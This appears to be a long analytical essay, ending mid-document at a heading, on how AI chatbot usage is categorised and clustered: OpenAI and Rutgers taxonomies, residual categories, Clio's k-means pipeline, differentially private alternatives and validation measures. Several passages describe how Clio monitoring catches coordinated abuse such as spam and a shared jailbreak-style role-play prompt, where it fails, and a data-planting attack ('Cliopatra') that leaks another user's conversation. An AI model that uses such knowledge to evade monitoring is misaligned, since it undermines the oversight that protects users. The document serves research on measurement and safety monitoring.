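Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that several clusters "have no counterpart in the OpenAI taxonomy", and name translation, self-reflection, online earning and current affairs. Of these, only online earning has no counterpart. The taxonomy has a label for translation, with "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?" among its examples, and another for relationships and personal reflection. The definition of "specific information" mentions current events, and its examples include a question about conflicts in the Middle East. In the study's own results from the 24 labels, Pakistan had the highest share of translation and Brazil the highest share of health and self-care.

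Uses such as health and translation were hidden because OpenAI publishes only the seven broad topics. Publishing all 24 labels by country would have revealed much of the pattern without any clustering. An earlier draft of *How People Use ChatGPT* said that a fixed taxonomy "cannot see" these uses. The later abstract says, more accurately, that the taxonomy folds them into generic categories.

Clustering did add some detail. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a label for translation can't show that people in Pakistan are mostly translating between Urdu and English. That is useful to know, but a company could learn it by adding a language tag to an existing category. (The tag would need care, since the language detector used in the study is known to make mistakes with Urdu typed in Latin letters.)

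Online earning and religion were missing from OpenAI's list of 24 categories. OpenAI's examples show that religious questions fall into different categories. "Is turkey bacon halal?" appears under cooking and "Summarize the Book of Matthew" under arguments and summaries, while a question about how to pray could be how-to advice or teaching. Even with the shares for all 24 categories, a reader could not calculate how much ChatGPT use is religious, because each of these categories consists mostly of other messages.

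Conversations about online earning are probably scattered across labels in the same way, but the paper doesn't break the cluster down by label. The researchers have released the topic label and cluster of every conversation in the study. Counting the labels of the roughly 5,000 conversations in India's cluster would show whether the classifier put most of them under one neighbouring label, spread them over five or six, or labelled them "other".

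Such a count would inherit the topic classifier's errors, which nobody has measured on these conversations. The paper says its authors validated every classifier against human labels, but their tests cover only the purpose of a conversation and the division into asking, doing and expressing. For topics, they compared their totals with OpenAI's published shares. Similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, and a difference could be real, because users in these four countries may differ from ChatGPT users as a whole.

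### How far the four-country figures reach

The online-earning cluster best supports the argument, but it is also the one most affected by how participants were recruited. They did small online jobs for pay, so they had an obvious interest in other ways to earn money online, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accept that this plausibly inflated the online-earning clusters. In India and Pakistan, participants had median ages of 25 and 24 and about three-quarters were men, while participants in Brazil were older and 55% were women. Some of the differences between countries may come from these differences in age and gender.

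Heavy users also count for more. The median participant contributed 60 conversations, while the average was 162. Pakistan's sample had only 206 people, and 20 of them could have produced its online-earning cluster of about 1,740 conversations with 87 each. So the study is good evidence that a widely used taxonomy can lack a category for something people do often, but it can't show how common online earning is among ChatGPT users in any of the four countries.

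The clusters also had gaps. Religion formed no theme in Brazil, but one of the researchers read a sample of conversations from there and found one in which the user pasted in a verse of scripture and described preparing for a religious role. Between 5% and 9% of each country's conversations ended up in no cluster. These were typically very short, off-topic, or full of code or mixed languages. Clustering therefore has a residual category too, and the mixed-language conversations in it are a plausible place to find local uses.

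### How the list makes the headline

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reached a different headline finding from OpenAI's because it used a different list of subjects. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 adults in an opt-in US panel had from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images.

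In OpenAI's data, by contrast, Rijo reports that Practical Guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, and health is only one of four categories within it. *How2Everything* reports that specific information, not health, was the most common of OpenAI's detailed labels in 2025, at 18.3%, followed by editing text, tutoring and how-to advice.

These results can all be correct. OpenAI prompts its classifier to identify the capability the user wants, so most of its labels are tasks, but a few are subjects, such as health and cooking. Rutgers asked only about subjects. OpenAI's classifier probably counts the request for a note to the babysitter about a child's ibuprofen as personal writing, while in the Rutgers study it would belong to a health conversation.

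The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides subjects. If Rutgers had listed symptoms and fitness as separate subjects, with 5% each, work would probably have been the headline use. With the same traffic, a use can rank first on one list and not show up on another.

The rate for a single subject varies just as much. Another Rutgers University report puts health at 22% of conversations, more than twice the 10.2%. For that report, a classifier checked every conversation for health and counted emotional support as part of it. Emotional support makes up a fifth of these health conversations, or about 4.4 points of the 22, so it explains less than half of the gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from conversations in which health arises but is not the main subject. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 5% of ChatGPT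 messages as being about health care, including insurance claims and bills. OpenAI's count covers messages worldwide and the Rutgers studies cover American conversations, so the three figures measure different quantities. But a safety team that planned its medical tests in proportion to traffic would run about four times as many using the 22% figure as using the 5% figure.

### Letting a classifier answer "none of these"

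*Open-set recognition* is classification in which an input may belong to none of the known categories. The classifier must sort familiar inputs into those categories and reject unfamiliar ones. Rejecting only low-confidence inputs can miss unfamiliar ones, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

This happens because of the way a conventional classifier calculates its confidence. It gives each category a raw score, *s*, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

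probability of category *i* = e^(*sᵢ*) / (sum of e^(*s*) over all the categories)

Here are invented scores for two questions and a list of only three categories:

| Question | How-to advice | Writing | Health | Probability of how-to advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I unblock a sink?" | 9 | 6 | 5 | 94% |
| "How do I get paid for short videos?" | 2 | −1 | −2 | 94% |

The question about the sink fits how-to advice well, and the one about videos fits none of the categories well. Their probabilities are the same because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores, which are three and four points in both rows. A probability of 94% means only that how-to advice fits much better than writing or health, so it may still be a poor fit.

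A *threshold* is the lowest probability at which the classifier may assign a label, and any message below it is labelled "none of these". Both questions in the table would pass a threshold of 90%. A request for a low-salt lasagne might not, because the classifier could split the probability between cooking and health, even though both categories fit. Thresholds are therefore better at finding messages that fall between two categories than messages that fall outside all of them.

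Raising the threshold rejects more unlisted messages, but also more ordinary ones. Suppose 600 of 100,000 messages belong to an unlisted use. If a threshold of 70% rejects half of the 600 and 3% of the rest, the rejected pile has 300 unlisted messages and 2,982 ordinary ones. If a threshold of 90% rejects 80% of the 600 and 10% of the rest, the pile has 480 unlisted messages and 9,940 ordinary ones, so the unlisted messages' share of the pile drops from about 9% to less than 5%.

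Another method compares a message's embedding with those of known members of each category and rejects the message if even the closest category is too far away. Unlike the probabilities, this distance measures how well a message fits. The method works poorly for a category as broad as "specific information", because almost any question will be near one of its members. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a version of it when they moved conversations out of badly formed clusters. A conversation joined another cluster only if it was similar enough to that cluster's centre, and otherwise stayed unassigned. As the very short and code-heavy leftovers show, a message can be far from everything else because of its form, without being a new use.

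Tests on text have found that recognising when a request fits no category is harder than sorting requests that do fit one. Larson and colleagues, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), gave classifiers requests from 150 categories, mixed with requests that belonged to none. The classifiers did well on requests from the listed categories but struggled to recognise that the others belonged to none. They were much weaker than the language models companies use now, so their error rates are no guide to those of current models.

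A language model with written instructions needs no numerical threshold, since it can answer "other". The wording of the prompt affects how readily it does so, and saying that "other" "should be pretty rare" discourages that answer. Some researchers set a numerical threshold anyway. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* labelled public chat collections with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and used only conversations with a complete set of accepted labels. Under such a rule, a use that the model can't label confidently may never be counted as "other", because its conversations are excluded from the analysis.

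To test how its own prompt handles an unlisted use, a company could delete an existing category such as "translation", label a sample of messages again, and count how many of the former translation requests are now labelled "other". If 5% are, the remaining 95% have gone to listed categories, and the company can see which ones. Repeating the test with several categories would give a range for the share labelled "other". The test may overestimate that share for uses such as online earning, which is similar to categories on the list.

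### The residual category as an alarm

The size of "other" is only a rough guide for an analyst who can't search for unlisted uses directly, because the published figures include more than unlisted uses under that label. OpenAI's "Other/Unknown" combines requests that fit no label, messages whose meaning is unclear, and questions about the model itself, such as "Who made you?". The category could therefore grow because a new version of ChatGPT had made people curious about the model. *State of the Prompt* also groups conversations whose subject was unclear with those whose subject was not on its list.

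The normal size of the "Other" category depends heavily on the taxonomy. *How2Everything* used OpenAI's labels and put 3.1% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.2% in WildChat, both public collections, under "Other / Unknown". *Dataset Signatures* used a different list on versions of the same two collections and on a third, and put 9.1% to 11.0% of conversations under "Other Topics". Part of the difference may be because *Dataset Signatures* allowed several labels per conversation. A share of 4% or 10% is therefore not a warning in itself, and only a change measured with the same list, prompt and model could be one.

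Some residual categories are so large that a change within them doesn't stand out. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. More than two-thirds of the programming traffic had the label "Programming/Other", so a new kind of programming task could grow to several per cent of all programming traffic and still be a small part of that category. Among legal requests, "Government/Other" made up 43.0% and "Legal/Other" 17.8%.

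A small residual category, by contrast, may be small only because the classifier rarely uses it. If the classifier labels 5% of the messages in a new use "other", a use with 0.6% of traffic adds 0.03 percentage points to the category, too little to show after rounding. To add 0.1 points, the use would need 2% of all traffic, or about 50 million messages a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. A sudden rise in "other" is a good reason to examine those messages, but months of steady figures are weak evidence that people have found no new uses.

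## How clustering finds uses nobody listed

An analyst who can't rely on an "other" category can cluster conversations to look for unlisted uses directly. The best-documented tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues describe and Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, design their own studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations.

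### From a conversation to a short answer

Suppose a woman in Multan, Pakistan, tells Claude that her cousin Bilal makes money from short cooking videos and asks how she could do the same. Claude gives her some advice about filming, and then she asks how to get payments from abroad into her bank account.

Her conversation counts only if it enters the sample. For their published results, Tamkin and colleagues used conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans and left out business customers. They drew some samples by picking conversations at random, which gives each one the same chance. They drew others by picking Claude's replies at random and then keeping one per conversation. This favours long conversations, so one with 20 replies is about ten times as likely to be selected as one with two. Sample size also matters, because a use that makes up one in 50,000 conversations will appear about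 20 times in a sample of a million but only about five times in a sample of 250,000.

Claude then reads the conversation and answers a question for each facet, though a simple program can handle some facets, such as the number of messages. For the user's request, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer must be in English and at most two sentences long, without names, places or any other proper nouns. Here it might be "get advice on earning money from short cooking videos".

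The summary omits Bilal and Multan, as intended. It may also omit the question about the bank account, because summaries of long conversations sometimes leave out some of the user's requests. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster. A use that mostly comes up as a second request could therefore be common and never form its own cluster.

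Removing proper nouns can also discard useful information. If thousands of people asked about the same payment app, each answer would mention only "a payment app", and an analyst couldn't tell that they all meant the same one. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters, including discussions of certain public figures and organisations.

A badly worded question can produce a pattern that isn't there. If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one, however little evidence it has. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's appendix, the facet is people's attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude that a user who asks for book recommendations dislikes running and prefers to sit still. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", which is in effect a residual category.

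The outside researchers ran into this problem. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had distorted the clusters. Such errors are hard to catch, since nobody in a research run can read the conversations behind a cluster.

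### Grouping the answers

An embedding model converts the short answer, rather than the conversation itself, into 768 numbers. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), which describes a Google system modelled on Clio, explains that this brings together conversations with similar content but different structure. The woman's long exchange about cooking videos can end up near somebody's one-line question about getting paid for dance clips.

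Clio then groups the embeddings with *k-means*, a standard clustering method. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the software looks for *k* centres that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*xᵢ* − *cⱼ*‖²

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of conversation *i*, and *cⱼ* is the centre of cluster *j*. The software adds up the squared distance from each conversation to its nearest centre. The usual procedure starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns every conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

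K-means has no residual category, so every conversation joins a cluster, even if it is far from the nearest centre. The clusters also depend on the starting centres, and Claude's summaries vary slightly between runs, so Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well. They think of conversations as varying continuously from one kind to the next, so any boundary between clusters is partly a matter of convenience.

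### What the number of clusters does to a small use

Whether online earning gets its own cluster depends on *k*. Giving two groups separate centres, instead of one shared centre, lowers the total by

*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*²

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the groups and *d* is the distance between their centres.

Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations includes 600 about earning money online and 8,500 ordinary requests for how-to advice, and the centres of these two groups are 0.5 apart. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between conversations and their cluster centres. Using an extra centre to separate the two groups lowers that total by about 140. Using it to split the 8,500 requests in half, perhaps into home repairs and everything else, lowers the total by 340, even if the halves are only 0.4 apart. K-means will therefore tend to split the big group first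 and leave the 600 conversations inside one of the halves.

With a larger *k*, the big group is already split into pieces. Splitting a piece of 1,000 requests into halves 0.4 apart reduces the total squared distance by only 40, while separating the 600 online-earning conversations from that piece reduces it by 94, so the small use now gets its own centre. A use that is very unlike everything else gets one at a smaller *k*, because the reduction grows with the square of the distance.

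With too many clusters, the 600 conversations might instead be spread across six that differ mainly in how Claude phrased the summaries, and an analyst would have to notice that all six describe the same use. In its appendix, Anthropic warns of this splitting and says that a single cluster can also combine several small topics.

Anthropic doesn't publish the values of *k* it uses because, according to Tamkin and colleagues, outsiders could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would probably go unnoticed as a separate cluster. But their cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters for a sample of 100,000. At that setting, a use with 600 conversations has a good chance of standing out, while one with 20 will usually share a cluster with something else.

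### Names, levels and a map

So far the clusters are only groups of numbers. To name one, Claude reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside, then writes a description that distinguishes the two sets. The name must fit most of the members and have at most ten words. A cluster of only the online-earning conversations might become "Earn money from videos and online tasks". If those 600 conversations were still in a cluster with 8,500 requests for how-to advice, only about three of the 50 summaries would mention earning money, and the name would almost certainly omit it.

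The prompts also include instructions for Claude to describe harmful topics without hesitation and to prefer names that make harm clear. This helps a safety team find leads, but according to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can end up labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". A name may therefore sound more alarming than a typical conversation in the cluster.

Few analysts want to start with a list of 1,000 cluster names, so Clio arranges the clusters in levels. It groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 similar clusters, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. With three levels, there might be 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 100 categories in the middle and 10 at the top.

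Claude has to place every cluster somewhere, and the top level can become very vague. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor, and another asked for examples of things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put both conversations in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who reads only that level will miss small uses for much the same reason that a reader of OpenAI's seven published topics will.

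Finally, people explore the results as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by language, growth or how concerning the conversations are, and open a broad category to see what is inside. In one example from the paper, an analyst opens "Writing", notices a large cluster called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search-engine optimisation), and marks it for review. Software groups the conversations and names the clusters, but someone still has to recognise that a cluster is missing from the company's taxonomy. Reading all 1,000 names at ten seconds each would take almost three hours.

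Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, at 2024 prices:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Summarising the conversations | $45.00 |
| Naming the clusters | $3.75 |
| Building the levels | $0.06 |

Reading the conversations accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost. An analyst who saves the summaries can try another value of *k*, to see whether a small use appears at a finer setting, for roughly the cost of naming the clusters again, about $4. If the facet turns out to be the wrong one, asking a new question means paying for the reading again.

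### Minimum sizes in research and safety runs

In research runs, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a very small cluster might describe an identifiable person or group. Claude also checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Depending on *k*, a use can have enough conversations to meet the minimum and still be dropped. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations, and 240 conversations are about earning money online. The analyst will see this use if k-means puts them all in one cluster, but Clio may drop them all if k-means splits them into three clusters of 80. Anthropic also merges some undersized clusters, which keeps the conversations in the results but can put unrelated activities under one name.

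Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect people better but hide more small uses. The change follows a 2026 test in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software.

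In safety runs, Tamkin and colleagues apply neither the minimum sizes nor the check on descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of the system. A safety analyst can therefore see a cluster of 30 conversations from two accounts that a researcher would not, if the sample, the facet and *k* allowed it to form.

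### Abuse that single conversations did not reveal

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse that Anthropic found in safety runs. In late September 2024, a large cluster consisted of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many different accounts. Each request was acceptable by itself, since many honest businesses want keywords. Investigators found that automated accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

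In another large cluster, many accounts had used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The individual conversations did break Anthropic's rules, but the company doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated, which a check on a single conversation couldn't have shown.

Anthropic also noticed a large amount of suspicious traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission. A research run might well have dropped this cluster because it came from too few accounts, no matter how many conversations it contained.

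Clustering suits this kind of abuse because automated accounts tend to make the same request repeatedly. Their summaries lie close together, and there are often enough of them to get their own cluster centre. A search for fixed phrases is easier to evade, and Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the operations used formats that would have got past one. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with records of AI agents. A search for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed some because models refuse in many different ways.

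The three cases show that clustering can uncover coordinated abuse, but not how reliably. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it removed, how large the clusters were, or how many suspicious clusters proved harmless. Staff reviewed the conversations by hand before acting, and the company doesn't automatically punish accounts based on clusters.

This method is poorly suited to finding a single act of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If only one conversation asks for help with a chemical weapon, k-means will group it with the nearest chemistry questions, and the cluster's name won't mention it. Clio may also miss people who spread a harmful project over several AI systems or disguise what they want, and it has no data on what anyone does after the conversation ends.

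An empty result doesn't prove that nobody is using AI in a particular way. If a use makes up one in a million conversations, a random sample of 250,000 has a 78% chance of containing no examples. Even when the sample does contain examples, clustering may lose them when it summarizes the conversations, groups them or names the groups. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations, or about five conversations at most. To count something so rare, an analyst has to know what to look for and check every conversation for it.

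### Clusters that leave some conversations out

*Density-based clustering* treats a cluster as a region where many points lie close together, separated from other clusters by regions with few points. BERTopic, a widely used tool that Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, normally uses a density-based method called HDBSCAN. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, and the method determines the number of clusters from the data. BERTopic leaves points in the sparse regions ungrouped and labels them as outliers. It describes each cluster with words that are much more common inside it than elsewhere.

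Density-based clustering can help find a small use if its members are very alike. With a minimum group size of 30, a batch of 40 nearly identical spam requests could form its own cluster, even next to a group of 8,500. K-means with 1,000 clusters might well have put the batch in a larger cluster. But if 40 people pursue a new use in 40 different ways, their points will be scattered, and density-based clustering will probably leave them among the outliers.

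New uses can get lost among the outliers, which are another residual category. K-means puts the same conversations inside named clusters, where an analyst is even less likely to look for them. With outliers, the analyst can at least cluster them again using a smaller minimum cluster size.

Density-based clustering also works badly where topics blend into one another. If conversations range continuously from recipes through cooking videos to earning money online, the method may join all three topics or leave many of the conversations ungrouped. Tamkin and colleagues tried using HDBSCAN to arrange their clusters in levels and found that it gave worse results than Claude.

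### Letting a language model propose the topics

A language model can also write the list of topics. *TopicGPT* (2023) gives a model some example topics and a sample of documents. As the model works through the sample, it is given the topics found so far and adds a new one when none of them fits. It then merges repeated topics, removes infrequent ones, and assigns documents to those that remain, with quotations as evidence.

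The model might add "earning money online" as a topic after reading the woman's conversation, without needing hundreds of similar ones. This is an advantage over k-means, but removing infrequent topics partly cancels it. The sample must also contain the use, and the example topics influence what the model treats as a topic. If they are all broad subjects such as "health" and "finance", the model may put the cooking videos under "finance" instead of adding a new topic.

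LLooM, which Michelle Lam and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two approaches. Tamkin and colleagues count it among the systems most similar to Clio. LLooM extracts short points from the texts, embeds and clusters them, and uses a language model to turn the groups into concepts. Unlike Clio, it then gives each concept a written test, and the model checks the texts against it. A conversation can therefore match several concepts or none, so the woman's conversation could count under both online earning and international payments.

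Analysts can also ask a model about a whole collection of records without building a list, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. For instance, they can ask what changed after a certain date. Dubois and colleagues also recommend letting a model answer "other" when it sorts records, as long as it explains why. An analyst learns far more from an explanation such as "wants to be paid for videos" than from the bare label. Dubois and colleagues treat such exploration as a source of hypotheses, which the analyst still has to test systematically.

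### Adding a guarantee of privacy

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions and on removing small clusters. They set no mathematical limit on how much one person's conversation can affect the output. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) reports that in an attack called Cliopatra, someone who plants conversations in the data can make a system like Clio leak sensitive information from another user's conversation.

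Anthropic considers such planting possible but far too difficult to be worth the trouble. An attacker wouldn't know when the sample was being drawn or what the researchers were asking, and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic. This argument is reasonable for occasional studies but would be weaker for a company that asked the same questions every week. The Imperial College test doesn't settle the matter, because it examined what an outsider could learn from published clusters.

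Liu and colleagues designed Urania to supply the missing guarantee through differential privacy, which OpenAI also uses for its counts. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it measures the clusters' sizes, then skips clusters that seem too small. A model picks keywords for sampled conversations from a fixed list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

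The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio it also found. In this table, epsilon is the sum of the settings for all the steps, and a lower number means stronger privacy:

| Total epsilon | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

OpenAI's topic shares remain accurate at an epsilon of 2, although that setting limits the effect of one message, while Urania's limits the effect of one conversation. A little noise barely changes a large count, but finding a new cluster depends on the positions of perhaps a few hundred conversations.

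Small topics may be the most likely to be lost. When the setting was lowered from 17 to 14, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but the share of topics recovered fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private version of k-means systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, although their test couldn't show which. Only about 300 clusters remained at the strictest setting.

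The keyword list also limits how Urania can describe a cluster. If none of the 200 keywords relates to income or video, Urania could place the online-earning conversations in their own cluster and still describe them as "cooking" or "social media". Some versions draw the keywords from the private conversations, with added noise, so a new use may enter the list once enough people have mentioned it.

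Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) don't use embeddings in *Calliope*, another Google system. They object that systems like Clio turn rich text into a fixed set of numbers, group the numbers, and then have to reconstruct what the groups mean. In Calliope, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. Software counts the keywords, and the model proposes topics from the most common ones. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, or to none, and the process repeats within each topic. Calliope also repeats the process on the conversations that fit no topic, to find topics it missed.

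For the private version, the software limits how many keywords each conversation can contribute, adds noise to the counts and discards any keyword below a threshold. Stronger privacy leaves fewer keywords, which makes the topics broader. In the researchers' tests, Calliope matched known labels better than Urania did and gave more accurate descriptions, especially under strict privacy. The tests measured how well each system described the data overall, but not how often either one finds a rare use.

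Online earning would be hard for this method to find. One person's keywords might be "cooking videos", another's "paid surveys" and a third's "freelance profile". Each phrase could fall below the threshold even if the use were common. When no keywords remain, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a list can still be meaningful. However, the list is a fixed taxonomy written by a language model, so it can include only uses that the model could have guessed.

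Neither Urania's guarantee nor OpenAI's covers everything one person writes, so someone with 300 conversations could affect the clusters far more than the stated limit for a single conversation. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, can cap each user's total contribution, but it measures only concepts fixed in advance. It could track online earning from month to month if that concept were on its list, but could not discover it otherwise.

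## How discovered clusters are checked

Reviewers can produce gold labels for a fixed taxonomy because they know its categories in advance. They can't do this for clusters, because analysts use clustering to find categories that nobody has written down. The same conversations can also be grouped in several sensible ways. For example, if users request a recipe and a shopping list for both lentil soup and flatbread, the four requests can be paired by dish or by type of document, and the two groupings have no pair in common. Researchers therefore check whether clusters have the properties that useful clusters should have, or they build a dataset whose correct grouping they already know.

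### Clio's test on invented conversations

Tamkin and colleagues built such a dataset to test Clio. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude then generated narrower subjects within each category and wrote 19,476 conversations about them, in 15 languages and with varied lengths and tones. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

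Accuracy varied little across the 15 languages tested, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. Urdu was not tested. Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the conversations and summaries Claude wrote were evasive about these subjects. Some of the subjects also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

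In the scored test, the researchers gave Clio the list of categories, so it did not have to discover them. They also ran it without the list and judged those results by eye. Most of the clusters were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where few analysts would look for them.

The planted topics were also common. Each had about 970 conversations, or 5% of the dataset, whereas a use with 0.6% of traffic would have had about 117 and a use with 0.01% only two. Missing the 0.6% use entirely would have lowered Clio's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The paper's chart of category sizes shows that Clio didn't lose a whole category, but the 94% accuracy figure alone couldn't rule that out, because the 6% of conversations that Clio misplaced come to about 1,170, more than a category contains. Because the researchers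 and Claude made up all the subjects, the test contained no use that would have surprised them.

### Separation scores

Some checks need no answer key. A *silhouette score* measures whether a conversation is closer to its own cluster than to the next one:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

Here *a* is the conversation's average distance from the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and analysts usually report the average over all conversations. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes an Amazon system that builds category lists from customer feedback. Its clusters had average silhouette scores of 0.38 for complaints about financial companies, 0.32 for product reviews and 0.31 for technical questions about Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

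A cluster of near-identical conversations gets a higher silhouette score than a varied cluster that is equally far from its neighbours. Suppose conversations about earning money online are on average 0.6 apart and 0.7 from those in the nearest cluster, which contains how-to requests. Their silhouette score is (0.7 − 0.6) / 0.7, or 0.14. A batch of nearly identical spam requests that are 0.05 apart and also 0.7 from the nearest cluster would score 0.93. An analyst who kept only high-scoring clusters would keep the spam and discard the conversations about earning money. The score also depends entirely on the embeddings, so it can't show whether people in the same cluster are trying to do the same thing.

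### Agreement between repeated runs

Clio's clusters change from run to run, and an analyst can measure how much with the *adjusted Rand index*. The index counts the pairs of conversations on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two conversations together or both keep them apart. It then corrects for chance with the same formula as kappa, so 1 means identical groupings.

Suppose one run groups six conversations as ABC and DEF, and another groups them as AB and CDEF. Of the 15 possible pairs, both runs put 4 together (AB, DE, DF and EF) and keep 6 apart, so they agree on 10, or 67%. The first run puts 6 pairs together and the second 7. If the conversations had gone into groups of these sizes at random, the runs would have agreed on average on (6/15 × 7/15) + (9/15 × 8/15) of the pairs, or 51%. The index is (0.67 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.32.

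A low index doesn't always mean a grouping is bad. The two ways of grouping the soup and flatbread requests have an index of −0.5, but both make sense.

The index can also stay high when a small use is lost. For example, one run might produce ten clusters of 1,000 conversations each and an eleventh of 60 conversations about earning money online. If a second run merges those 60 conversations into one of the large clusters and changes nothing else, the index is still 0.99. To learn whether a particular use survives, the analyst has to look for its cluster in each run.

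*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) matched clusters one by one in this way. Its system looks for unusual groups of patients in New York City's emergency departments. The researchers ran it on all the visits from March and April 2020 and again on 90% of them, and 22 of the 30 highest-scoring clusters matched across the two runs. Most of the top clusters came from the first wave of COVID-19, so the test is better evidence about large, obvious events than about faint ones.

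Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, try to reduce the variation. Their system has a language model group explanations of robot failures several times, with the same instructions worded differently each time, and then reconcile the results into one list. The list should then depend less on the wording of one prompt, but the model could drop a rare failure that appeared in only one of the groupings.

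Repeated runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. If Clio's summaries always leave out the question about a bank account, no run will produce a cluster about international payments.

### Checks by human reviewers

People can check a cluster with an *intrusion test*. A reviewer sees five summaries from one cluster and one from another, in random order, and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would succeed one time in six. If reviewers do much better than that, the cluster's members have something in common that people can recognise.

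An outsider from the nearest cluster makes a more useful test than one from a distant cluster, because almost anyone can spot a limerick among five questions about ibuprofen. Even then, a cluster can pass when it contains a small use that the test misses. If 600 conversations about earning money online share a cluster with 8,500 how-to requests, there is a 71% chance that none of the five summaries will be about earning money.

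Reviewers can also check whether a cluster's name fits its members. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. The names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of those from conversations that safety tools had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyse a stock.

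Those are good results, but a vague name is rarely wrong, and the vaguest of Clio's top-level names would fit nearly any conversation. The reviewers did penalise some vagueness, since the flagged clusters failed mostly because their names were too generic about the type of harm. A stricter test would give reviewers only a cluster's name and a mix of conversations from the cluster and similar ones from outside it, and ask them to pick out those that belong.

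Checking a cluster's members also can't reveal conversations that belong in it but were placed elsewhere, as when k-means splits conversations about earning money online into six clusters.

### TaxCE's three measures

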